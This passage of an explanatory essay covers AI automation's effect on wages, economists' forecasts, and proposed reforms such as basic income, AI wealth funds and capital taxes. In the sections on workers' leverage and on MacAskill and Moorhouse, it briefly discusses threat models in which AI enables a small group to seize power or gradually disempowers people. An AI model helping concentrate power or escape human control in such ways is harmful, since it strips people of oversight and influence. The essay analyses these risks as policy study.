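| Bout of automation | Many go quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapses, then starts to recover around year 9 |

With the assumed starting values, pay falls by nearly two-thirds from its initial level. In the baseline AGI scenario, output then grows at 18% a year while pay stays flat. Pay also collapses before machines can do everything, so in the aggressive scenario a government that correctly predicted the date of AGI and timed its reforms for that year would be about two years late. In the bout-of-automation scenario, households would need support for several years but not permanently.

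The scenarios differ in how fast automation proceeds relative to investment in new machines. With the simulation's values, faster automation speeds up wage growth until the tasks left to people are shrinking by 9% a year. Beyond that rate, faster automation slows wage growth, and above 18% a year wages collapse. These thresholds are based on the generous assumption that machines in a fully automated economy produce half their own value every year. If machines were less productive, investment would be slower and wages would collapse at a lower rate of automation.

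Other changes to the model matter as much. If minerals or other resources in fixed supply receive a tenth of income, pay peaks after about ten years even under business as usual, and labor stops being scarce after 25 years. If AI also speeds up technological progress, machines and workers both become more productive, and pay can rise again. If society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, pay would keep growing even when machines could do everything.

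These scenarios are not forecasts. Korinek and Suh took the five- and twenty-year timelines from an estimate that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. They also assume that firms use machines as soon as machines can do the work more cheaply than people, with no delay for reorganising a business or satisfying a regulator. In Restrepo's analysis, the transition depends heavily on what holds automation back. If firms know how to automate a job but have to wait for enough computing power, workers move to other work gradually and total pay keeps rising. If computing power is plentiful but automating the job requires a new algorithm, pay in that occupation can drop suddenly when someone finds it.

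### What economists and forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues asked people to predict such effects in numbers. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Respondents took about eight hours on average. They forecast the US economy as they expected it to be, then again under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

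- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It can do half the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory.

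AI counted as having an ability only if it matched people on cost and reliability, whether or not businesses were using it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 13% chance, and the public gave it 18%.

The table gives the economists' median forecasts. The participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

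| Measure | Recent figure | 2030 | 2050 | 2030 if rapid | 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Participation rate | 62.6% | 61.0% | 58.3% | 59.1% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | about 4% | 5% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 50% | 52% | 45% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
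| Median household income | $80,610 | $83,967 | $93,175 | $87,000 | $100,000 |

Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expects changes with precedents in American history. The annual labour force participation rate was last below 60% in the 1960s, when fewer women had paid jobs, and the richest tenth last held 80% of wealth in 1939. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. The rest comes mainly from an ageing population.

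These forecasts imply that total pay in 2050 would be higher in the rapid scenario than in the economists' ordinary forecast, rather than collapsing. If growth changes steadily between the two forecast dates, GDP in 2050 is $54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario and $43.7 trillion in the ordinary forecast. Multiplying each figure by workers' share gives total pay of about $24.6 trillion and $21.9 trillion, so workers would receive a smaller share in the rapid scenario but about 13% more money. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but the forecasts for household income are consistent with this result.

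AI experts expected a larger shift. In the rapid scenario, they forecast 5.3% growth for 2050, with unemployment at 8% and workers' share at 40%. That unemployment rate is still lower than the 10% to 20% that Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 could arrive within five years.

The economists differ from Korinek and Suh mostly over how quickly people will adopt AI. In the rapid scenario, AI can do most work by 2030, yet the median economist expects people to use generative AI in only 24% of working hours that year and 62% by 2050. The economists expect delays like those that followed electricity and personal computers. They also expect care and service jobs to grow from 46% of the labour force to 57% by 2050 in the rapid scenario. In the models, this kind of movement into the remaining human tasks keeps pay up.

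There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the medians. Only a small fraction of the 4,866 experts invited by Karger and colleagues took part. The economists who responded were younger and more often European than those invited, though reweighting the answers changed little. The survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards past values. It also closed before METR's assessment of Anthropic and the mathematical results of autumn 2026, so economists might now give the rapid scenario more than a 14% chance.

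### What knowing the date would settle

Karger and colleagues found that economists disagree about jobs mainly because they expect different effects from the same AI progress, so a reliable date for AGI would not bring their forecasts together. About 60% of the variation in their forecasts of labor force participation in 2050 came from each economist's own uncertainty, 40% from different predictions for the same AI scenario, and only 0.2% from disagreement over how likely each scenario was. For GDP growth in 2030, different predictions for the same scenario accounted for 16% of the variation, and disagreement over the likelihood of each scenario accounted for 0.3%.

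If the economists knew for certain that the rapid scenario would arrive in 2030, their median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 would fall from 58.3% to 55%. But the typical economist would still be uncertain, with an 80% range from 45.5% to 61%. At the lower end, tens of millions of people would leave the workforce, while at the upper end participation would hardly change from today.

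This is a problem for an argument that starts from a date, because singularity forecasts mostly support its premise about the date, while the economists disagree about its premise that a transformation follows. A person could accept all of the AI Futures Project's dates and still expect pay to rise. LEAP provides a small test of this. In February 2026, its panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than respondents to the main survey had, but the two groups' economic forecasts hardly differed.

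One limit of this finding is that each scenario combines cognitive and physical abilities, so two economists who both imagined "rapid" progress may have pictured different robots. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, since most people who departed from the descriptions assumed faster software and slower robotics. A bigger problem is that the economists' forecasts differ only modestly between scenarios, so disagreement over which scenario is likely can't explain much of the disagreement in their forecasts. The choice of scenario would be decisive for someone who expects superintelligence to replace nearly all workers within a few years, but the sample included few such people. Cunningham's 2025 argument that the whole debate depends on AI progress may therefore hold for disputes between economists and such people, even though it fails for disputes among economists.

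### Supply, demand and Cai Fang's two phases

In *Cai Fang*, the Chinese labour economist Cai (2026) treats AGI as a possible "singularity" that would divide automation's effect on jobs into two phases. In the first, automation destroys jobs that need little skill and creates ones that need more. Cai argues that more skilled people are then replacing less skilled ones, even though it looks as if machines are replacing people. The economy can create new jobs only as fast as people acquire the skills for them, so unemployment and inequality rise together. In the second phase, AI agents and robots match or surpass people and tend to replace them in all jobs, so having more skill than other workers no longer protects anyone.

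Cai thinks the first phase is well under way and sees early signs of the second. His account resembles Korinek and Suh's curve, except that it depends on the skills people can acquire instead of the machines firms can build. It gives no date for the change. In *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (June 2026), he added that AI's effect on employment is unfolding quietly and may become visible suddenly. He also said job destruction might outpace job creation because a firm profits at once from replacing a worker, while the benefits of creating jobs go to society and take longer to arrive.

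A fall in pay could also reduce demand for goods. *Caixin Global's Preparing for the Inevitable Shock of AI* (2026) reports that another economist, Luo Zhiheng, expects AI to widen income gaps and affect consumer spending. *Artificial intelligence, recessionary pressures and population health* describes a possible loop in which professionals who lose their jobs compete for lower-paid work and push down wages there. Households then spend less, and firms that have never used AI lose customers and cut jobs too. People who keep good jobs may also spend less because they fear losing them.

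This loop could make a transition much worse, but it doesn't show that an automated economy must collapse for lack of customers. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, output keeps growing after wages collapse because the owners of capital consume part of their income and invest the rest in more machines. They assume that markets always clear, which excludes recessions from the model, so their results can't rule out a slump during the transition. If one occurred, governments would have reason to support spending quickly, as they have in past recessions without knowing in advance when those would start.

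### The evidence so far

The clearest sign of trouble is in the employment of young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), whose work Karger and colleagues review, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to others after generative AI spread. Older workers were largely unaffected. Pay in the exposed jobs rose, which suggests firms were employing fewer, more experienced workers.

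Other studies make it less certain that AI is the cause. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a similar fall among young workers in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted generative AI. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found that the mix of American occupations had stayed broadly stable. Davis (2026) found that employment in sectors highly exposed to AI had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen.

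A study that finds no effect on employment may have been unable to detect one. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compares such findings with a benchmark in which every hour that workers say AI saves them becomes a cut in employment. If AI saved workers in an occupation 2% of their time, employment would fall by only 2% even if employers turned all of that time into job cuts, and a study with a margin of error of five percentage points would probably miss it.

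Layoffs that companies attribute to AI are hard to interpret. Companies choose which reason to give, and investing in new technology sounds better than losing customers. Layoff counts also leave out reduced hiring, which is where an effect on young workers would mostly appear, and they don't subtract jobs created elsewhere. A sharp rise across many industries would be worth investigating, but it wouldn't show how much work AI has replaced.

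National unemployment was about 4% at the start of 2025 and has not jumped since. This is good evidence against mass joblessness today, but it is little help in predicting a collapse. The figure excludes people who have given up looking for work, which is why Karger and colleagues relied mainly on labour force participation. Participation fell from 62.6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, but ageing alone would push it down. Unemployment also would not rise during the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, in which wages fall but everyone who wants a job has one.

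Rising pay would not rule out a later collapse, because in these models pay rises before it falls. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten machines per worker and tasks that substitute poorly for one another, pay rises faster and faster until machines can do about 80% of tasks. It then drops by about 85% as that share grows to about 90%.

Workers' share of income should fall before pay does. In the four-machine example, it has already fallen from 100% to 72% by the time pay peaks. The actual US share has been falling since long before generative AI, by about 0.4 percentage points a year from 2000 to 2023 in Jones and Tonetti's data, so a further slow decline would be weak evidence of AI's effect. Even in the economists' rapid scenario, the share falls by only about 0.7 points a year, to 52% by 2030. The decline would be unmistakable in Korinek and Suh's aggressive scenario, where the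 share falls from 66% to 18% or less in about three years.

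## Why institutions are said to need changing beforehand

In Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario, wages collapse after about three years. A government could wait until then to respond. Some people who want earlier reform argue that new institutions take too long to build, or that workers would by then have lost the power to demand them. Others argue that some agreements can only be made in advance, or that ownership of the machines will be hard to change later.

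### How long a reform takes

Chace makes the plainest case for preparing early. He favors 2040 as the date of the economic singularity. Leaders of AI companies have suggested it could come this decade, but he thinks that is too soon because human inertia slows automation. He worries more about the speed of the change than its date. As long as machines can't do some paid jobs, displaced workers can move into them, so nearly everyone stays employed but changes jobs more and more often. Once machines can do those jobs too, employment collapses in what he calls an avalanche. He warns that without a plan, the result could be mass starvation and panic.

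In Korinek and Suh's model, pay falls while everyone who wants a job still has one, and workers' share of income falls even earlier. A government that watched pay as well as unemployment would therefore have some notice of Chace's avalanche. Whether that would be enough depends on how long the government takes to respond, and two American programmes show how widely response times can vary.

In June 1934, President Franklin Roosevelt appointed a committee to design a system of social insurance. He signed the Social Security Act fourteen months later, but retired workers received no monthly pensions until 1940. In 2020, the first pandemic payments, of up to $1,200 per adult, reached bank accounts about two weeks after the law passed.

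| Programme | Law signed | First payments | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security monthly pensions | August 1935 | January 1940 | 4 years 5 months |
| First pandemic payments | 27 March 2020 | mid-April 2020 | about 2 weeks |
| Second pandemic payments | 27 December 2020 | 29 December 2020 | 2 days |

Much of the difference comes from what each programme had to do. Social Security pensions depend on past earnings, so officials first had to give tens of millions of workers a number and start recording their wages. Congress also chose to delay the first monthly pensions until 1942, though in 1939 it moved the date earlier. For the pandemic payments, the tax authority already had many people's bank details from their tax returns. People who didn't file returns, often because they were poor, had to register and could wait much longer.

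The pandemic payments were also small compared with wages. The first round came to about $270 billion. American workers now receive about 55% of the country's annual output of just over $30 trillion, so the same sum would replace their pay for about six days. The government borrowed the money, which it could not keep doing if the population permanently lost its wages. The government can send people money within days if the records exist, but finding a lasting source for the money is a much larger reform.

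Chace's own date of 2040 leaves time for such a reform. The first monthly pension came about five and a half years after Roosevelt appointed his committee, so a government that expected the economic singularity in 2040 could start a reform of that size in 2034. If the date were 2030, it would already be too late to finish. The case for starting now therefore depends on the chance that the singularity might come before 2040, or on politics taking longer than administration. Politics often does take longer. Germany adopted state old-age insurance in 1889, 46 years before the United States did.

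Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, sets the most literal deadline. In *The Last Economy* (2025), he gives societies roughly a thousand days to remake their economic institutions before AI takes away most of the market value of human mental work. Counted from the book's publication in August 2025, they end around May 2028. That is enough time to send payments using existing tax records, but not to build a new program like Social Security.

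A countdown also hides how uncertain the underlying forecast is. Eli Lifland's range for the Automated Coder spans more than forty years, and that milestone concerns only programmers at one company, so nobody can justify counting down in days to a change in the whole economy.

### Whether workers would lose their leverage

A second argument concerns power. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies invest in people because people produce taxes and profits and can remove leaders who neglect them. If AI did the work, governments could fund themselves with taxes from AI companies, schools and welfare would no longer bring in revenue, and strikes would cost employers nothing.

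They compare this with the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil doesn't need an educated population to tax. In Equatorial Guinea, a small circle around the president controls the oil money, and most people remain extremely poor.

The comparison also provides evidence that the outcome is not fixed. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Equatorial Guinea with Oman. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers spending more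 on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this incentive would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect threats early and use autonomous drones against an uprising.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a broader version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose influence in each area, and the losses reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could spend their profits lobbying for laws that suited them. No one has to seize power for this to happen. People lose influence gradually, so no single date marks the point at which reform becomes impossible.

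The best reason to doubt both arguments is that people can vote whether or not they work. Most pensioners no longer work and so can't strike, yet rich democracies spend more on pensions than on almost any other kind of support. Norway shows that voters can also share in income that hardly depends on their labour. It put its oil revenue into a public fund that is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine accept the example but think few countries could copy it, because Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil.

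That reply is stronger for some countries than for others. The rich democracies already have most of what Norway had, although their institutions could weaken. For them, the argument about leverage is mainly a reason to protect elections, courts and a free press, so that voters can choose taxes and welfare later. In countries without those institutions, the loss of workers' leverage could be decisive.

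In Korinek and Suh's model, pay peaks while employers still need workers badly. Workers could win major concessions at that point, but they have little reason to ask for a new system while their pay is rising. By the time pay has fallen enough to persuade them to seek one, they have less bargaining power.

### What can be left to later AI

A sceptic can reply that better AI will make most preparation unnecessary, because no tax reform will help if superintelligence turns against people, and if it does what they want, they can ask it to design the reform. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) answers this objection for a wide range of problems that could arise if AI drove a century of technological progress in a few years.

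MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. If AI is about to greatly speed up drug discovery, for example, years of searching for drugs by hand will soon count for little. But people have to prepare for problems that arrive before AI can help solve them. A group could use moderately capable AI to take control of a country, and a later superintelligence could not restore the balance because the same group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators now depend on supporters to run the state and put down revolts, but would no longer need them if they had a loyal automated army and civil service. Votes might then also stop protecting people who no longer work.

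Other problems arise later but have solutions that are available only early on. Countries are negotiating norms for autonomous weapons now, and such norms can last. The last major treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence would not necessarily make people agree to them faster. Leaders also have to be chosen early, because their terms usually last for years and whoever holds power when superintelligence arrives will decide how to use it.

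People will make some agreements only while they don't know who is going to win. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of controlling all the power and resources after superintelligence arrives. A guaranteed 20% share would give it the same amount on average without the 80% chance of getting nothing, so a cautious government would prefer the guarantee. Rivals could therefore agree beforehand to share, but after one of them has won, it no longer has that reason to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same reasoning within a country. Nearly every American might now support rules against a tiny group taking control of the government, but people who expected to belong to that group would resist them.

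A promise to share the income of an automated economy should be easier to pass now, while few people can be sure whether they will own much of it, than when the owners are known. But the eventual owners would have to keep the promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is very challenging, though they think AI itself could help. A parliament can repeal an ordinary law, so passing one early achieves little unless courts, voters or other countries can still enforce it.

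They also separate economic tasks that Chace's call for a plan groups together. Later AI may be much better than today's officials at setting tax rates or finding out what each household needs, so those details can wait. But it could not decide on its own authority who is entitled to a share.

### Who owns the machines

Early owners of AI might also keep their advantage permanently. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that full automation will probably make inequality grow without limit, until the heirs of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors own almost everything. They build on the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to become more concentrated, which they think was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

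The rich save more of their income and can earn more on what they save. *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, because large funds can hire better managers and invest in more kinds of assets. These advantages affect incomes less while workers receive over half of what the economy produces. If nearly all income went to owners of capital, incomes would become as unequal as wealth, and people without wealth could no longer catch up through wages. According to Forethought's *will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell expects inheritance and family dynasties to become far more important after automation, and thinks poor countries might stop catching up with rich ones.

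A simple calculation shows how quickly wealth could become concentrated. Suppose two groups each own half of all wealth and reinvest everything they earn. If one group earns 10% a year and the other 5%, the first owns 80% after thirty years. In a booming economy where they earn 30% and 20%, the first group reaches that share in about seventeen years. A government would have many years in which to tax the richer group. The gap would grow the longer it waited, but compounding alone would not make the gap permanent.

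Trammell and Patel regard a global progressive tax on capital as essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme, according to Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). They want the tax to be worldwide because inequality would become permanent if owners could move their wealth out of its reach or grew powerful enough to block it. Governments would need time to agree on such a tax, and they would have to do so while they still had the power to impose it.

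The technology writer Ben Thompson doubts that AI could do everything while property law stayed as it is. Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* summarises his view that an AI disaster is more likely than a world of capital hoarders. He also notes that people found valuable new work after most farming jobs disappeared. His doubt about property law is a good reason not to assume that today's shareholders will own the economy of 2100. But early ownership could still cause a few decades of extreme inequality, which could do a great deal of damage before the law changed.

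### What Jack Clark asked the IMF for

The most prominent recent call to act early came from inside an AI company. *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) reproduces a lecture Clark gave on 17 October at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank in Bangkok. He told economists, bankers and policymakers that the singularity had begun. *Import AI 480* defines the singularity as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them. This definition is close to Vinge's but does not require superhuman intelligence.

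Clark's main evidence was that AI could now do original science. One example was TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra's percentage score first appeared to be in the high eighties. When the physicists checked the answers the model disputed, they found several errors in their own calculations, and its score rose to 49 out of 50. Clark argued that such work tests creativity, and that AI able to do it should also become better at AI research. Shortly before the lecture, he had moved his forecast for AI that can design its own successor from 2028 to 2027.

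He also said that, in Anthropic's modelling, US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI learned to complete a broad range of tasks unaided and businesses adopted it quickly. 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026) puts current output at slightly over $30 trillion, so the economy would have to grow by about 10% a year for four years. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected 3.3% growth in 2030 even if AI surpassed people at most tasks. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports another survey, by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which roughly four-fifths of each group expected little change in the world between 2026 and the end of 2030. Clark's figure depends on fast adoption, and he offered no evidence that adoption would be that fast.

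His requests to officials had little to do with wages. He wanted governments to invest in laboratories, robots and scientific equipment, because billions of AI scientists would otherwise have too few places to test their ideas, and he wanted discoveries to reach clinics and factories faster. He also asked for strict human oversight of AI in biological research, probably new rules for AI-run AI research, and "restraint" in developing the technology. He said people had "a handful of years" to become wiser. He proposed no changes to taxes, welfare or the ownership of AI in the lecture, so someone can believe that the singularity has begun without drawing Chace's conclusion.

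Clark came closer to that conclusion in an interview at the same meetings. When Bhatt, in *Bangkok*, asked him about policy, he said that as finance minister of a low-income country he would not spend money on power plants or data centres. He would put a little into measuring how AI was affecting jobs, some into graduate work placements, and the rest into existing companies or other ways to profit from the AI, science and robotics supply chains. He also advised countries not to let foreigners buy those companies. This applies a version of the ownership argument to countries instead of households.

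Clark has an interest in the audience believing him. 财联社 notes that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and was reportedly valued at around $1.5 trillion. Anthropic benefits if investors think its product is about to transform the economy, and more robotic laboratories would mean more customers for its models. Rules written in a hurry could also suit the large companies that helped write them.

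Other parts of Clark's message would cost Anthropic money. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*, reports that Anthropic proposed in September that leading companies find a coordinated way to pause development. Clark told a panel the day before the lecture that companies must not make these decisions alone. People outside the industry can check some of his evidence, such as the physics results. They can't check Anthropic's economic modelling in the same way, so the $44 trillion figure deserves more suspicion than the test scores. AI companies' self-interest is not an objection to the arguments of MacAskill and Moorhouse or of Drago and Laine, because those arguments don't depend on trusting a company's forecast.

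### Waiting for a crisis

Governments often pass measures in an emergency that they would debate for years in normal times, as they did during the pandemic in 2020. Chace agrees that people react quickly in a crisis. But he argues that governments had a rough blueprint in 2020 because pandemics had happened before, and that they have none for the end of paid work.

The history of Social Security partly supports him. The Great Depression created the political will for the program, and without that crisis Congress might not have passed it for many more years. But the stock market crashed in October 1929, unemployment reached about a quarter of the workforce in 1933, and monthly pensions did not begin until 1940. Emergency payments could now fill much of such a gap, provided the government can still borrow and still answers to voters. If Drago and Laine are right about leverage, the government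 is more likely to stop answering to voters than to lose its ability to borrow.

Reforms made early may fit the wrong future. A country might build a system for permanent mass unemployment and then face the temporary slump Korinek and Suh describe, or wages that fall while everyone stays in work. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede much of this. They imagine a century of intellectual progress happening between 1925 and 1935, and admit that even people trying hard to predict its main challenges could not have foreseen many of them.

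One response is to prepare without choosing a final design. Import AI describes "Radical Optionality", a proposal by the Institute for Law & AI for governments to build the capacity to audit AI companies, require transparency and protect whistleblowers, while avoiding heavy regulation for now. Clark, in *Import AI 473*, summarises similar advice from RAND that the United States should spend now to keep its options open, because much about the next phase is unknown. Both proposals concern AI policy. The equivalent for welfare would be complete payment records and better wage data, which would be useful in almost any future. The approach is weaker for ownership, because delaying the choice leaves today's owners in place.

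Laws passed early can also change before they take full effect. In August 1939, about five months before the first monthly pension, Congress amended Social Security to add benefits for wives, children and survivors. The first design was incomplete, but the tax, the wage records and the agency to run it already existed.

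## The reforms proposed, and whether dates or triggers should start them

People who expect AI to replace paid work have proposed basic incomes, taxes on wealth or computing, public ownership of AI companies, and stronger unemployment insurance. Few say when a reform has to be working, so any deadline usually comes from someone else's forecast. They say more about who would pay, which affects how long a reform would take to set up.

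### Incomes without a funding plan

In April 2018 Kurzweil predicted that universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would be common in developed countries by the early 2030s and worldwide by the end of that decade. He said people would be able to live very well on it, but he did not urge governments to adopt it. The early 2030s come soon after 2029, when he expects human-level AI. Asked how countries with large deficits would pay, he said massive deflation would make goods much cheaper, according to Axios' *Ray Kurzweil*.

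In November 2023 Elon Musk told Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that AI would eventually make jobs unnecessary and that people would have a "universal high income" rather than a basic one. The phrase describes an outcome but does not specify how it would be funded, how much people would receive or when it would start.

Even if prices fall, the government would still have to tax the people who own the machines to support people who have lost their pay. If prices halve, someone with $20,000 can buy twice as much, but someone who has lost all their pay still can't buy anything. Deflation would let the government keep that person out of poverty with a smaller payment, but at unchanged tax rates its revenue would tend to fall along with prices. Land in popular cities might not get cheaper at all.

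### Altman's tax on companies and land

In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued that AI would shift power from labour to capital and leave most people worse off unless policy changed. He proposed taxing companies and land, because he expected them to make up most of the value in the future economy. Each year, large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value in new shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. An "American Equity Fund" would distribute the shares and cash to every citizen over 18.

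Altman valued American companies at about $50 trillion and private land at about $30 trillion, and counted 250 million adults.

- Companies: 2.5% of $50 trillion is $1.25 trillion, or $5,000 per adult in shares.
- Land: 2.5% of $30 trillion is $0.75 trillion, or $3,000 per adult in cash.

At 2021 values, each adult would therefore get $8,000 a year. Altman assumed that both values would roughly double in ten years, which would raise the payment to $16,000. He lowered this to $13,500 because the tax itself would reduce the assets' value.

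That would help, but it would not replace wages. American workers' pay now comes to about $60,000 a year per person aged 16 or over, so if all pay disappeared, $13,500 would replace less than a quarter of it. Most of the $13,500 would also come as shares, which people would have to sell to pay rent.

The shares matter more for ownership. If citizens kept them all, they would own 22% of the companies after ten years and half after about 27. The plan would therefore slowly reduce the concentration of wealth that Trammell and Patel expect, but only if people who needed money did not sell their shares to the wealthy.

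A tax on spending could raise as much. Karger and colleagues estimate that a 0.7% value-added tax (VAT) would raise roughly $120 billion a year, or about $435 for each American aged 16 or over. Paying each of them $13,500 would take a rate of about 22%, close to the standard rate in much of Europe. If shops passed on the whole tax, the payment would buy only what $11,100 buys now. The main advantage of a VAT is that most rich countries already collect one. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), 37 of the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have a VAT, all except the United States. Britain could raise its rate in one budget, but the United States would first have to create the tax.

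### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund owns assets on behalf of citizens and can pay them the returns. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed one for the United States. According to Fortune (2026), AI companies would provide part of the starting money, and the fund would invest across the AI economy and pay its returns directly to Americans. OpenAI gave no formula for the companies' contributions. The funds in Norway and Alaska, by contrast, receive a legally set share of resource income.

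By June, politicians were discussing equity stakes in AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported industry estimates that the companies might donate between 1% and 5% of their shares. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would require a 50% contribution.

Anthropic was reportedly valued at $1.5 trillion this autumn. A 5% stake in a company of that value is worth $75 billion, or about $270 per adult. If the fund paid out 4% of its value each year, each adult would get $11 a year. A 50% stake would pay each adult about $109 a year. Stakes in ten such companies would pay ten times as much, still far less than a wage.

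These sums are small because AI companies are still worth little compared with what the economy pays its workers. If AI took over most of their work, the companies might be worth many times more, and the payments would grow with them. The fund is therefore a kind of insurance that pays most when people most need it. It could still fail if the profits went to chipmakers, landowners or customers instead of the companies in the fund, which is a good reason for it to hold a wide range of assets.

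David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, called Senator Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). A more specific worry is that a government that relied on dividends from AI companies would have a reason to regulate them lightly. Non-voting shares would not remove that problem, because the government would still lose money when a safety rule cut profits.

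### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

The wealth fund is one part of OpenAI's 13-page plan. *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss* (Small, 2026) lists others, including a shift from taxing payrolls to taxing capital gains and trials of a four-day week at full pay. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and the plan sets no tax rates.

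Anthropic's 2025 paper presented nine ideas, mostly from outside economists and lawyers, and sorted them by how severe AI's effects might be. One would pay American employers $10,000 a year for each trainee. Another would initially spend about $700 million a year to help workers displaced by automation, which is only $700 each if a million people lose their jobs.

The paper also describes two taxes on AI that suit different stages of AI's development. A token tax would fall on the text and other output that AI companies sell, and so mostly on the people who use it. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood think it could work while people still account for most consumption. If AI systems became major consumers of resources, a tax on computing hardware might work better, although it would discourage investment. A government choosing between these taxes today would have to guess which stage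 it was preparing for.

The company's later plan is more definite. Anthropic (2026) uses the unemployment rate as the main signal for when to do more.

| US unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone, training grants, wage insurance, tax credits for firms that retrain staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, monthly payments when benefits run out, rules to slow job losses |
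| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, new taxes, possibly basic income or wealth funds |

Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. Anthropic cites American evidence that it gets people back to work and largely pays for itself, but studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

Anthropic names possible policies for the highest level of unemployment but endorses none of them. The singularity argument would apply at that level, so the plan is least developed for the situation the argument is about. Anthropic also gives no figure for "historical peaks". If the threshold were the 1933 level, a government would not act until unemployment was higher than in the Great Depression.

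Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also promised an initial $200 million for research on AI's economic effects, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to promise support to people who lose out. Anthropic says it is willing to pay its fair share, but that promise is hard to test because it doesn't commit to a particular tax.

O'Neill and colleagues object to the goal these plans share. They think building advanced AI in an economy organised around growth makes AI's dangers worse, and they propose limiting resource use and treating AI as a commons. If AI caused mass unemployment, they would also want a wealth tax and a basic income. Strict resource limits would slow data centre construction, which might delay job losses but would also leave less new income to share.

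### How economists ranked six policies

Karger and colleagues surveyed people on six policies, each considered on its own: retraining, modernised unemployment insurance, basic income, a tax on computing, a job guarantee and a "Manhattan Project" for AI. The "Manhattan Project" would spend the $120 billion from the VAT on AI research and infrastructure.

Retraining had the most support among the economists, with 72% in favour and 20% against. They split almost evenly on basic income, with 37% in favour and 38% against. More of them opposed the tax on computing (46%) and the job guarantee (57%). The public differed most from the economists on the job guarantee, which 57% of the public supported, compared with 14% of economists.

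If AI progress were rapid, economists expected even retraining, the favourite policy, to raise the share of adults in the labour force by only one percentage point in 2030, or about 2.8 million people. That would make up for less than a third of the fall they expected in that scenario. They gave retraining only a 10% chance of becoming law. They expected a basic income to lower labour force participation by two percentage points.

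This ranking suits a future in which most people still have jobs, because retraining is only useful if there is other work to train for. Anthropic describes the evidence on traditional government retraining as mixed, while shorter courses linked to particular employers have raised incomes significantly. In Chace's economic singularity, even the best course would not lead to a job, and a basic income that drew people out of the labour force would do little harm because employers would not need them.

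### Which reforms depend on the date

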